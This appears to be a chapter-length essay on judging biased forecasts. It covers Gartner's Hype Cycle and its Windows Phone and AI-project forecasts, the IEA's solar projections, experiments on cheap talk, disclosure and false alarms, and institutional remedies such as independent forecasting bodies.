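Gartner's best-known chart is the Hype Cycle, which its analyst Jackie Fenn introduced in 1995. Each edition places a few dozen technologies along one curve. Expectations rise to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and recover to a "plateau of productivity", where mainstream use takes off. A symbol beside each technology shows how long Gartner expects it to take to reach the plateau: less than two years, two to five, five to ten, or more than ten. Another symbol marks technologies that Gartner expects to become obsolete before they reach it.

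A technology's position on the curve is almost impossible to score. Gartner publishes no measurement of expectations, so nobody can prove that a technology it placed just after the peak was still climbing. The time symbols are easier to test. Gartner has said the plateau starts when roughly 20–30% of a technology's target audience has adopted it, so a scorer needs to know who that audience is and how many of them use the technology. Even then, the scorer can't check calibration, because Gartner attaches no probabilities to the symbols.

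She can check the symbols against each other without adoption figures. Suppose Gartner marks a technology "five to ten years" in 2010 and again in 2016. The first symbol means the technology will reach the plateau between 2015 and 2020, and the second means between 2021 and 2026, so at least one must be wrong. If the dates moved later in nearly all such contradictions, the earlier symbols were too optimistic as a group.

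Researchers have mostly tested the shape of the curve instead. In 2010 Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer objected that it combines two curves, one for expectations and one for the technology's maturity, which have different units and can't simply be added. In 2016 Ozgur Dedehayir and Steinert looked for the pattern in Gartner's own reports and found inconsistencies. They thought the idea of a peak, a disappointment and a recovery was worth keeping, though not necessarily Gartner's model of it.

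The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's charts for emerging technologies published since 2000 and counted more than 200 technologies, about 50 of which appeared in only one year. Only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, appeared early and then moved along the curve roughly as predicted. This is weaker evidence against Gartner's forecasts than it seems, because the firm makes a new selection each year and may drop a technology to make room for a newer one. But when Gartner drops a technology, it also stops updating the predicted date, and readers may forget there was a forecast to score.

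*The Economist* estimated in 2024 that only about a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence, and that six in ten of those that enter the trough never recover. The curve does not show these failures. On that estimate, a buyer who waits for a technology in the trough to recover would usually be disappointed.

### Windows Phone in 2015

Forecasts of market share are easier to score. In February 2011 Nokia, then the largest maker of smartphones, announced it would abandon its own operating system, Symbian, for Microsoft's Windows Phone. On 29 March IDC forecast that Windows would have 20.9% of the smartphone market in 2015, according to the table reproduced in MSPoweruser's *IDC Expects Windows Phone To Be No.2 Smartphone OS By 2015*. Gartner forecast 19.5% nine days later.

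| Operating system | IDC forecast for 2015 | Gartner forecast for 2015 | Actual share in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 45.4% | 48.8% | 82% |
| iOS (Apple) | 15.3% | 17.2% | 16% |
| BlackBerry | 13.7% | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Windows | 20.9% | 19.5% | 1.9% |

The last column adds up Gartner's quarterly sales counts. Windows' share fell from about 2.5% at the start of the year to 1.1% in the fourth quarter (Gartner 2016). IDC's forecast was therefore 19 percentage points too high, and Gartner's was nearly 18 points too high. Gartner had forecast sales of about 215 million Windows phones, but only about 27 million were sold.

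Gartner's error was apparent before 2015. It had also forecast that Windows would have nearly 11% of the smartphone market in 2012, as eWeek's *Android to Command 49% Smartphone Market Share* reported at the time, but the actual share was about 2.5%.

Both firms seem to have assumed that Nokia's customers would stay with Nokia. Gartner attributed Microsoft's rise to second place "solely" to the alliance, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner* (2011). In IDC's table, Symbian loses 20.7 points of market share between 2011 and 2015, and Windows gains 15.4, about three-quarters as much. The fraction is almost the same in Gartner's figures.

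Critics questioned this at once. In Redmond magazine's *Smartphone Market To Grow* (2011), the journalist Larry Dignan pointed out that Nokia wouldn't have many Windows phones on sale until 2012 and that customers who left in the meantime might not come back. Weintraub (2011), in *IDC*, accepted the firm's figures for 2011 but had "no idea" where it got its figures for 2015. That IDC and Gartner agreed was little reassurance, because both were interpreting the same announcement.

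Gartner and IDC seem to have expected the established companies to keep much of their business in a market that Android was about to take over. Microsoft and Nokia stood to gain from the forecast and were the kind of companies that buy analysts' research, so a favour to Microsoft remains possible, but the forecasts contain little sign of one that this mistake doesn't explain. Both analyst firms also gave BlackBerry more than 10% of the market, though it had no new alliance to justify this. They underestimated the whole smartphone market, which a firm that wanted to please phone makers in general would have overstated. Gartner expected it to reach 1.1 billion phones in 2015, and IDC's June update put the total at 982 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smartphone market up 55% in 2011* (2011). It reached 1.42 billion.

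In its June update, IDC also made its forecast conditional. Windows would take more than 20% "assuming that Nokia's transition to Windows Phone goes smoothly", as MacDailyNews' *IDC* (2011) quotes it. The transition didn't go smoothly, but events still tested the forecast, because a smooth transition was most of what IDC was forecasting.

### Forecasts about AI projects

Gartner now publishes many forecasts about AI. Four of the more widely reported ones show how hard such statements can be to settle.

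| Published | Forecast | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Traditional search-engine volume will fall by 25% | "By 2026" | Deadline ambiguous; Google still reported growing queries in 2025 |
| July 2024 | Companies will abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after a trial version | End of 2025 | Deadline passed; probably right |
| June 2025 | Companies will cancel more than 40% of AI-agent projects | End of 2027 | Open |
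| June 2025 | AI agents will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions | 2028 | Open |

The best evidence for the second forecast is a 2025 S&P Global survey, which found that the average organisation had scrapped 46% of its trial AI projects before putting them to use. The survey covered all kinds of AI, so it isn't an exact test. Even if correct, the forecast wouldn't show much foresight, because trials are meant to identify which projects to drop, and Gartner gave no usual rate of abandonment for comparison.

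Gartner also didn't specify which projects to count in its forecast about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Suppose companies start 100 agent projects in 2025, 300 in 2026 and 900 in 2027, and cancel half of them when they are a year old. By the end of 2027 they will have cancelled half of the projects started in 2025, but only 200 of the 1,300 ever started, or about 15%. The forecast would be right by the first count and wrong by the second.

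Gartner's prediction that customers will cancel 40% of their projects may be good for its business, even though it doesn't seem to flatter vendors. Gartner told shareholders in its annual report for 2025 that AI would be "transformational" and that both enterprises and vendors would need help with the changes. A firm that sells such help benefits if readers believe that AI agents will soon make 15% of decisions and that many projects will fail without good advice. Its advocacy incentive therefore favours forecasts that make a technology seem important and difficult. These forecasts can be too high or too low, so an auditor who looks only for excessive optimism will miss some of the incentive's effects.

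### The International Energy Agency and solar power

Governments created the International Energy Agency (IEA) after the 1973 oil shock and provide most of its budget. Its annual *World Energy Outlook* describes several scenarios for the world's energy supply. For many years, these scenarios included much less solar power than the world later built.

The central scenario had about 2,100 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels in 2040 in the 2017 edition, about 2,500 GW in the 2018 edition and about 3,100 GW in the 2019 edition. A forecaster who expects to raise her central estimate next year should raise it now, so a run of revisions in one direction suggests that she is missing something. In 2025, global solar capacity passed the 2018 edition's figure for 2040.

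| IEA publication | Type | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *World Energy Outlook* 2018 | Scenario | About 2,500 GW in total by 2040 | 2,960 GW by the end of 2025 |
| *Renewables 2018* | Forecast | About 1,000 GW in total by the end of 2023 | 1,400–1,600 GW |
| *World Energy Outlook* 2025, current policies | Scenario | 540 GW added a year, on average, to 2035 | 605–690 GW added in 2025 |
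| *World Energy Outlook* 2025, stated policies | Scenario | About 650 GW added a year, on average, to 2035 | 605–690 GW added in 2025 |
| *Renewables 2026* | Forecast | About 600 GW added a year, on average, 2026–2031 | Open |

The ranges reflect different ways of counting. The IEA's own figure for 2025 is 605 GW, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). *Trends in PV Applications 2026* (2026), from IEA PVPS, a separate research programme linked to the agency, gives about 690 GW and the total of 2,960 GW. Since two careful counts of the same year can differ by 14%, an auditor should give little weight to small errors, but the older errors are far larger than that.

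The IEA's latest *World Energy Outlook* came out on 19 November 2026, during a crisis over oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, but its main scenarios changed little from the year before, according to Evans's *IEA* (2026). EcoPortal's *ECO-Lógica* (2026) reports that renewables supply half the world's electricity by 2035 and become the largest source of energy of any kind in the early 2040s. Earlier in November, Hannam's *Reality keeps surprising the IEA* (2026) described a new book on the agency's persistent underestimates of solar.

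### Scenarios that people read as forecasts

The IEA replies that its scenarios are not predictions, and it stresses in the 2025 edition that "none of [these scenarios] should be regarded as a forecast" (quoted in Evans and Nam, 2025, *IEA*). Each scenario shows what would follow from particular assumptions. The current policies scenario includes only policies already in law or in force. The stated policies scenario adds those that governments have firmly developed, and the net-zero scenario works backwards from a limit on global warming.

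The reply has some merit. If governments add subsidies that a scenario left out, fast growth in solar doesn't refute the scenario. The reply also has some merit for predicted dates for AI that assume governments won't stop development.

But the condition covers only policies. The IEA also has to make judgements about engineering and markets, such as how fast panels will get cheaper, how fast factories will expand and how well electricity grids will cope, and it can be wrong about all of these even if no law changes. According to pv magazine, annual solar additions in the 2025 edition's current policies scenario stall at about their 2024 level, mainly because so much solar power is difficult to connect to the grid.

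The IEA also publishes projections that it calls forecasts in its *Renewables* series, which has the title "Global Renewable Energy Forecast" in *Renewables 2026* (2026). These forecasts have also been too low. The 2018 edition forecast almost 600 GW of new solar worldwide by the end of 2023, but the world added at least 1,000 GW.

Comparing the two 2018 publications gives a rough idea of how much the policy assumptions matter. At its average pace, that year's central scenario would have reached about 950 GW by the end of 2023. The forecast gave 1,000 GW, and the lower count of what the world had built by then is 1,400 GW. So moving from a scenario to a forecast closed only about a ninth of the gap. (The comparison isn't clean, since the forecast's main case also relied heavily on existing policies. A better test would be to rerun the old model with the policies that governments later adopted.)

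Readers have some excuse for treating the scenarios as forecasts. Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* quotes the agency describing its stated policies scenario as the "prevailing direction of travel", which many people would take to mean a central estimate. Journalists go further, as in the TaiyangNews headline *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*, which presents the more pessimistic of two scenarios as the agency's prediction.

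The IEA's reply therefore answers the charge that individual scenarios were wrong predictions. It doesn't address critics who think the agency's models underestimate how fast a cheap technology can spread, and it is little help to a government that planned its electricity grid around the central scenario for lack of a better guide.

### Why were the numbers too low?

Straight-line extrapolation could produce most of this record without any motive to bias the forecasts. The world added nearly 100 GW of solar in 2017. The 2018 edition's figure for 2040 required only about 91 GW a year after that, which meant no growth in annual installations for more than two decades. Annual installations actually grew by about 25% a year between 2017 and 2025. At that rate, a forecaster who assumes installations will stay flat for five years will predict just under half of the capacity added over that period.

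Institutional caution is another possible explanation. A government that expects too much solar power may run short of electricity, while one that expects too little may build gas plants it doesn't need. If the IEA thinks a shortage is worse, it could deliberately state a low quantile of its own distribution. Its errors would then be in the opposite direction from those of an analyst firm that exaggerates markets to please vendors. But solar installations should sometimes have fallen short of a cautious forecast, about a quarter of the time if the agency was stating its 25% quantile. A lower quantile would fit the record better, but the IEA has never announced one, and it would be strange not to disclose such a large deliberate margin in a report that governments use for planning.

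The solar industry's own forecasts help to separate caution from plain error, because a trade association has an incentive to publish high forecasts. In 2018 the association SolarPower Europe thought global solar capacity would most likely reach about 1,030 GW by the end of 2022. The actual total, by its own later count, was about 1,180 GW. Its forecast was 13% too low, while the IEA's central scenario, assuming growth at the scenario's average pace, was about a quarter too low. The remaining difference may reflect caution, policy assumptions or the association's enthusiasm. But the association also underestimated solar power, so much of the IEA's error probably came from the difficulty of forecasting such fast growth.

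The association's foreword to *Global Solar Market Outlook 2026-2030* (2026) tells governments that if their policies keep pace, the next terawatts (thousands of GW) will arrive "even sooner than currently expected". This combines a forecast with a request, but the request is at least open.

Supporters of solar power have long suspected the IEA of protecting fossil fuels, while supporters of oil suspect the reverse. Some American Republicans say its projections of an early peak in demand have discouraged investment in oil and gas, according to Evans and Nam. NCEA's *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts* welcomes the 2025 edition as a "consequential recalibration" and warns that poor projections can lead governments and investors to waste money. These opposite complaints don't prove that the agency is neutral, since its projections could be too low for both solar and oil. But an agency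 that wanted to protect fossil fuels would hardly have shown demand for coal, oil and gas all peaking by 2030, as the IEA's central scenario did in 2023 and 2024.

There is better evidence of outside influence on one decision. The IEA dropped its current policies scenario in 2020, finding such a future "difficult to imagine", but restored it in 2025 after months of pressure from the Trump administration and placed it ahead of the stated policies scenario. The United States provides 14% of the agency's budget. The timing links the change to an interested party, as it did for the earnings analysts whose bias was strongest before share sales. But the IEA still published the stated policies scenario, so the pressure seems to have affected mainly what readers saw first. The pressure also came far too late to explain solar projections from 2017 or 2018.

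*IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the IEA expects the world to add 3,600 GW of solar from 2026 to 2031. That averages 600 GW a year, almost the same as the agency's count for 2025, so the IEA is again forecasting no growth in annual installations. If installations kept growing by 25% a year, the total would be about 8,500 GW. But critics who assume that the IEA is always too low would also be extrapolating, and this time its forecast may be closer. Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* describes a fall this year in additions of renewable power as a whole.

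## Experiments on how audiences read biased forecasts

Critics of the IEA add to its solar forecasts, and people who follow Elon Musk have learned to add years to his dates. Correcting for a known bias this way works as long as the forecaster doesn't adjust in response. But if she expects the correction, she can exaggerate more to offset it, and the old correction will be too small.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a sender can communicate to a receiver when the two want slightly different things. Suppose a forecaster knows how serious a danger is on a scale from 0 to 1, and every value was equally likely beforehand. A minister, who doesn't know the danger, will choose a level of spending on the same scale. The minister wants the spending to match the danger, while the forecaster wants it to be 0.1 higher. Each loses the square of the gap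 between the actual spending and their preferred level. Both know this setup, and the forecaster faces no direct penalty for misstating the danger.

### Why the minister can't just subtract 0.1

Suppose the danger is 0.5. If the minister believed whatever he heard, the forecaster would say 0.6, so he subtracts 0.1. She expects this and says 0.7. He subtracts 0.2, and she says 0.8. She always adds back what he subtracts plus another 0.1, so her stated figures rise until they cluster at the top of the scale and carry no information. Recovering Omar's median by mechanical decoding required assuming that he wasn't reacting to his readers.

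The forecaster can still convey something by being vague. Suppose she says only "low" or "high", meaning that the danger is below or above some boundary x. On hearing "low" the minister spends x/2, the middle of the lower range, and on hearing "high" he spends (1 + x)/2. She will use the words honestly only if she doesn't mind which of the two he spends when the danger is exactly x. Her preferred spending at that point, x + b, where b is her bias, must therefore lie halfway between them:

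x + b = ½[x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½(1 − 4b).

Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) work through an example with a bias of 0.1 in *Noisy talk*. The boundary is then 0.3, and the minister spends either 0.15 or 0.65. No finer division works at this bias. When the bias reaches 0.25, the boundary falls to zero and the forecaster can't convey anything.

The word "low" narrows the danger to less than a third of the scale, while "high" leaves more than two-thirds open. So the minister learns more when the forecaster speaks against her own interest. The forecaster's bias also hurts the forecaster herself. Her expected loss is 0.041, compared with 0.01 if she could commit to telling the truth and the minister knew it.

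These results depend on there being no penalty for lying. Blume and colleagues describe a later model, by Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani, in which lying carries a penalty or some listeners are credulous. If the scale also has no upper limit, a sophisticated receiver in that model can work out the truth exactly from an inflated message. Arrival dates have a limit, however, because nobody can warn that a machine will arrive before today.

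### More honesty than the theory allows

Cai and Wang (2003; journal version 2006), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested the theory on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, a computer showed the sender a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9), the sender sent the receiver a number, and the receiver chose an action from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by matching the secret number, while senders earned most when the action exceeded it by a fixed amount that both players knew. Nobody was paired with the same partner twice.

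The table compares the correlations the theory predicts for the most informative outcome with those observed among the students. A higher figure in the "honesty" columns means that messages followed the secret number more closely, and a higher figure in the "trust" columns means that receivers followed the messages more closely.

| Sender's bias | Honesty, predicted | Honesty, actual | Trust, predicted | Trust, actual |
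|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

Communication got worse as the sender's bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel had predicted. But except at the smallest bias, senders were more truthful, and receivers more trusting, than the theory predicts.

When the bias was 4, receivers discounted senders' messages, but not by enough. Senders said "9" in 332 of 580 rounds. In those rounds, the secret number averaged 6.0 and receivers' choices averaged 6.6. When senders said "7", the averages were 4.1 and 4.8.

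In one session, 32 students played 31 rounds at this bias. Cai and Wang used the senders' messages to calculate what a receiver would have earned by following each of several simple strategies.

| Receiver's strategy | Average points per round |
|---|---|
| Believe every message | 58.2 |
| Ignore every message and choose 5 | 71.6 |
| Assume that senders add 4 to the truth, up to the maximum of 9 | 71.9 |
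| Respond in the best way to senders' actual habits | 76.6 |
| What receivers actually earned | 65.7 |

The average receiver would have done better by ignoring the messages. The messages contained useful information, but subtracting the known bias recovered almost none of it because senders exaggerated in different ways. Two of the 32 students usually told the truth, eight usually added their bias to the true number, and ten usually said "9" whatever the number was. Four sent roughly the messages that worked best on the receivers in the experiment, and the other eight followed no consistent pattern.

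Economists explain the surplus honesty by saying that some people dislike lying and others don't think enough steps ahead to lie well. Lafky, Lai and Lim try to separate these two explanations. Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, tracked senders' eyes during a similar game and found that their pupils widened more when they told bigger lies. That fits either explanation, because both guilt and mental effort can widen pupils. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found the same surplus honesty among players in Taiwan, but behavior came closer to the theory in a simpler version of the game with three possible numbers instead of five. So at least some of the honesty seems to come from confusion. A company or campaign group that plans its public statements carefully may behave more like the theory's sender than a student does.

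Real debates also have several advocates, whose motives the audience has to guess. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon (2016) gave each receiver two senders whose preferences were private. Both senders consistently exaggerated, and did so more as the experiment went on, and communication broke down. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a founder's and a campaigner's exaggerations will cancel out when the audience hears both.

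### Disclosing an interest

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether people judge biased advice better when they know the adviser's motive. Participants guessed the value of jars of coins after a brief look from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had studied the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Some guessers knew that their adviser would gain from a high guess, and others didn't.

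Advisers with an interest in accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who wanted a high guess suggested about $20 when the guessers didn't know this, and about $24 when they did. Guessers who knew subtracted more from the suggestion than those who didn't, but the difference was smaller than the extra $4 that advisers had added.

Cain and colleagues think disclosure made the advice worse for two reasons. Advisers expected the guessers to subtract something from their suggestions, so they raised them to compensate, as the forecaster does with the minister. Advisers also felt freer to exaggerate once the guessers had been warned.

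Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, discusses why listeners subtract too little. Even experts find it hard to estimate how strongly a motive affected a particular adviser. Many patients accept that gifts influence doctors in general but can't imagine that they influence their own doctor. People also struggle to ignore a number, even an irrelevant one. In one experiment Cain describes, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the result as a year, and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. Their guesses moved towards that year. Similarly, a reader who hears a founder predict "under five years" may use five years as a starting point, even if they know the founder is about to raise money.

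One remedy in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) was to show people biased and unbiased advice side by side. Readers could likewise compare a founder's predicted date with one from somebody who has nothing to gain, though people arguing about technology seldom agree on who has nothing to gain.

Other experimenters have found disclosure less harmful. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters gave their conclusion in the title of a 2013 paper, *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*. In 2009 Bryan Church and Xi Kuang reported that disclosure reduced bias when listeners could also punish their advisers. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict of interest often avoided one if they would have to disclose it. Similarly, requiring researchers who make forecasts to list their consulting clients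 may do little for readers, but it might persuade some researchers to turn the clients down.

Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Cain is defending his own earlier result, but the point applies to technology forecasters, who usually believe much of what they say.

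Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make things worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Minozzi and Woon's senders also had rivals, but needing clients gives an adviser a reason to be accurate that an advocate seeking only influence lacks.

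### False alarms and trust

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, measured how quickly people stop responding to false alarms, which Roulston and Smith had to assume. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, and leaving the roads untreated brought a large penalty if they froze. Participants saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature and advice from a decision aid, which gave some groups more false alarms than others.

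In an experiment with 354 participants, those who received more false alarms trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and made worse decisions. The effect was significant but moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). Making false alarms slightly rarer didn't noticeably help, but when the probability of freezing was included, participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

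Stating a probability may help because it changes what counts as a mistake. Advice to salt the roads looks wrong if the night stays mild, but someone who heard "30% chance of freezing" should have expected a mild night. An AI forecaster who publishes a 20% chance for 2027 is protected in the same way, as long as people remember the 20%.

In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms. They couldn't tell from their data what each victim thought of the warning, but the danger was real and the warnings came from a public agency, so the cry-wolf effect probably also occurs outside laboratories.

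### Do audiences punish doubt?

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons reported 11 studies, with 4,806 participants, that tested the common belief that audiences reward certainty. If audiences did, forecasters would have a reason to state one bold date. Participants received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast, and then rated the advice or, in some studies, chose between two advisers.

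Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who said that one outcome was "more likely" than another. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, however, they did dislike it when a confident adviser added "probably". When they had to choose, most preferred the adviser who expressed uncertainty about the event over the one who claimed to be certain.

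Doubting oneself is different from describing an uncertain world. Ruth could say "I'm confident that there's a one in four chance within five years" without seeming weak. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later tested whether people are more likely to choose an adviser's forecast over their own when it comes with a range, such as "95% sure it will be between 1% and 9%". In all but one of their studies, the range made people at least slightly more likely to choose the adviser's forecast.

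These results weaken the excuse that the public won't listen to probabilities. But forecasters competing for a headline still have to interest an editor first, which tempts them to exaggerate. The studies didn't test this step, because they included no editors and their participants had already agreed to read the advice.

### Large and small investors

Stock analysts publish recommendations such as "strong buy", "buy" and "hold", and tend to make them too favourable, especially when their employer also helps the recommended company sell its shares. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, used New York Stock Exchange records to see how investors respond. They assumed that large trades came mostly from institutions and small trades mostly from individuals.

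| Recommendation | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Buy | Buy |
| Buy | No reaction | Buy |
| Hold | Sell | No reaction |

Large traders in effect treated each recommendation as one step less favourable than stated, while small traders took it literally. In an earlier version of the study, Malmendier and Shanthikumar also found that large traders discounted favourable recommendations more when the analyst's employer had a conflict of interest. Small traders did not make this distinction and lost money as a result. They may have been naive or found it too much trouble to look up each analyst's employer.

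The blog Overcoming Bias turned these findings into a joke guide for small investors, in which "buy" means "hold", or "sell" if the analyst has a conflict of interest. If every small investor followed it, analysts would have a reason to inflate their recommendations further. They may have done so anyway. Cain reports that "buy" recommendations outnumbered "sell" recommendations by about six to one in the early 1990s and by 50 to one at the end of the decade, although a booming stock market could explain some of the change.

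Stock analysts issue both recommendations and earnings forecasts, and comparing the two is a way to separate sincere optimism from salesmanship. An analyst who is sincerely optimistic about a company should be optimistic in both. In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007), small traders followed the recommendations but not the earnings forecasts. An analyst who wants to sell shares to small investors therefore has more reason to inflate the recommendation than the forecast.

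### From minutes to years

Laboratory participants usually learn the truth within a minute, but they don't always get better at reading messages. Receivers in Cai and Wang's experiment didn't improve over 31 rounds. Cai and Wang cite another set of experiments in which receivers did become less gullible. Those experiments ran for 60 rounds and included a summary of how everyone else had played. An audience for technology forecasts may see a handful of outcomes in a decade, so it has little chance to learn this way. People therefore probably discount known exaggeration too little outside the laboratory as well.

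It is less clear that audiences discount biased forecasts too little overall. Most of the experiments gave senders a real motive for bias and told receivers exactly what it was. Members of the public often have only a guess about a forecaster's motives, and the guess can be wrong, as it might have been for the worried forecasters who underestimated AI revenue. Experiments in which the sender always has something to gain can't measure the harm of distrusting an honest sender.

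The false-alarm results are harder to apply to technology forecasts. LeClerc and Joslyn's participants received many similar warnings and paid each time they salted a road unnecessarily. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2027, most people who read about *AI 2027* will have experienced one false alarm that cost them nothing. They may dismiss it, or remember it for years because there was only one.

In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported on three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, some of whom read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but didn't reduce their concern about harms that AI is already causing, which worried them more than catastrophe did. This is evidence against the criticism that such warnings distract the public from present harms. But participants answered soon after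 reading a few headlines, and the experiments didn't test whether they would trust the people behind such warnings again after a forecast date had passed.

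## Keeping forecasts apart from recommendations

Listeners rarely correct for a forecast's exaggeration by the right amount, even when they know the forecaster's motive. A forecaster can make this correction unnecessary by publishing her probability separately from her advice, or by leaving the advice to someone else.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that thieves will learn to copy a common type of electronic key card within two years. A museum has so much to lose that it should replace its locks at any probability above 5%, while a small hotel should replace them only above 40%. If the forecaster says 20%, the museum will correctly replace its locks and the hotel will correctly keep its own.

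If the forecaster says 50% because she is worried about the museum, the museum does what it would have done anyway, and the hotel buys locks it should not have bought.

### Blame and the warning threshold

American intelligence agencies did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, and critics said they had failed to put the available evidence together. The agencies then reported weapons of mass destruction in Iraq that didn't exist, and critics said they had read too much into the evidence. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this "accountability ping-pong". An agency criticized for missing a threat starts warning on weaker evidence, which produces more false alarms. When critics attack it for those, it goes back to demanding stronger evidence. Changing how much evidence it requires doesn't make its analysts any better at telling real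 threats from imaginary ones.

In an invented example, analysts score many governments on the evidence that they are unstable, and issue a warning when a government's score passes a threshold. Unstable governments score one point higher on average than stable ones, and scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point.

| Situation | Threshold | Unstable governments that get a warning | Stable governments that get a warning |
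|---|---|---|---|
| Before any blame | 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| After blame for a miss | −0.5 | 93% | 69% |
| After blame for a false alarm | 1.5 | 31% | 7% |
| Better analysis, with a gap of two points | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |

Blame moves both percentages in the same direction. Only better analysis produces more correct warnings and fewer false alarms at once.

Tetlock and Mellers want agencies to put numerical probabilities on precisely defined events and to score them with a rule that treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Over many forecasts, these scores would expose an analyst who inflates probabilities to draw attention to a threat. The agency would then offer its political overseers a choice of scores that weight misses and false alarms differently. These scores would have to apply the weights to decision thresholds, because simply multiplying the penalty for misses would reward analysts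 for exaggerating. A politician who finds even a 1% chance of a hidden weapon intolerable could argue that in public, but couldn't press analysts to raise the estimate.

They also want agencies to invite their critics to take part. People who think China is expansionist and people who think it is defensive would each say beforehand what evidence would change their minds. If the Chinese navy then acted more aggressively than the second group had expected, that group might have to lower its confidence in its view from 90% to 75%.

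The main political obstacle is that somebody has to decide how to weigh misses against false alarms. Few politicians would admit to accepting any risk of missing a radiological bomb in an American city. But tolerating no misses means accepting unlimited false alarms, which is impractical, and anyone who sets a limit on false alarms will look callous if a bomb goes off. Tetlock and Mellers concede that far-sighted politicians may prefer to go on blaming the agencies. The agencies also have a reason to stay vague, because an analyst who writes that violence "could" break out avoids blame whatever happens.

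The scoring part of the proposal is feasible. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes reported on 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit that used numerical probabilities, and found them well calibrated and, if anything, slightly underconfident. Politicians have sometimes chosen the weights too, at least where no enemy is involved. Dutch flood policy, for example, aims to keep the yearly chance of dying in a flood below 1 in 100,000 for everyone who lives behind a dyke.

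### Who controls the numbers

Planners may face more direct pressure than intelligence analysts do. In 1990 Martin Wachs, an American professor of urban planning, wrote that planners, engineers and economists had told him their superiors repeatedly sent back forecasts for new public transport lines until the numbers were impressive enough to win federal money. A planner could often comply without plainly lying, because the number of passengers in twenty years depends on assumptions about population, fares and petrol prices, and she could pick the favourable end of each range.

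Wachs relied on what people told him, but a later comparison of forecasts with outcomes partly supports him. In 2005 Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied 27 rail projects and 183 road projects. On average, the railways carried about half as many passengers as forecast, while the roads carried about 10% more traffic than forecast. Some of the rail error would occur even if planners were honest, because governments tend to build the lines with the highest forecasts, which are the most likely to be too high. But governments select roads too, and the road forecasts were slightly too low on average, so selection alone doesn't easily explain the rail error.

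One remedy is to take the forecast away from whoever wants the project, and governments have done this in different ways.

| Body | What it publishes | Who controls the forecast | Who decides what to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met Office, Britain's weather service | Chances of rain, and colour-coded warnings of severe weather | Its own forecasters | Councils, railways and households |
| Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain | Five-year forecasts of the economy and public finances | A committee of three | The chancellor |
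| Chile's expert panels | Estimates of trend growth and the long-run copper price | Outside economists | The government, under a budget rule that uses the estimates |

The Met Office gives advice, but each of its warnings shows separately how likely the weather is and how bad its effects could be. A railway with unusually weak bridges can use the likelihood and make its own estimate of the damage. The Office for Budget Responsibility must by law base its forecasts on the government's policies and may not examine alternatives, so it can't imply a recommendation by showing that a different tax would work better.

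Independence seems to reduce bias in budget forecasts. In 2011 the economist Jeffrey Frankel examined official forecasts from 33 countries. On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2% of national income one year ahead and by 1.5% three years ahead. Chile's forecasts were not too optimistic on average, which Frankel credited to its independent panels. But Chile is only one country, and copper prices rose a great deal during the period, so luck may have helped.

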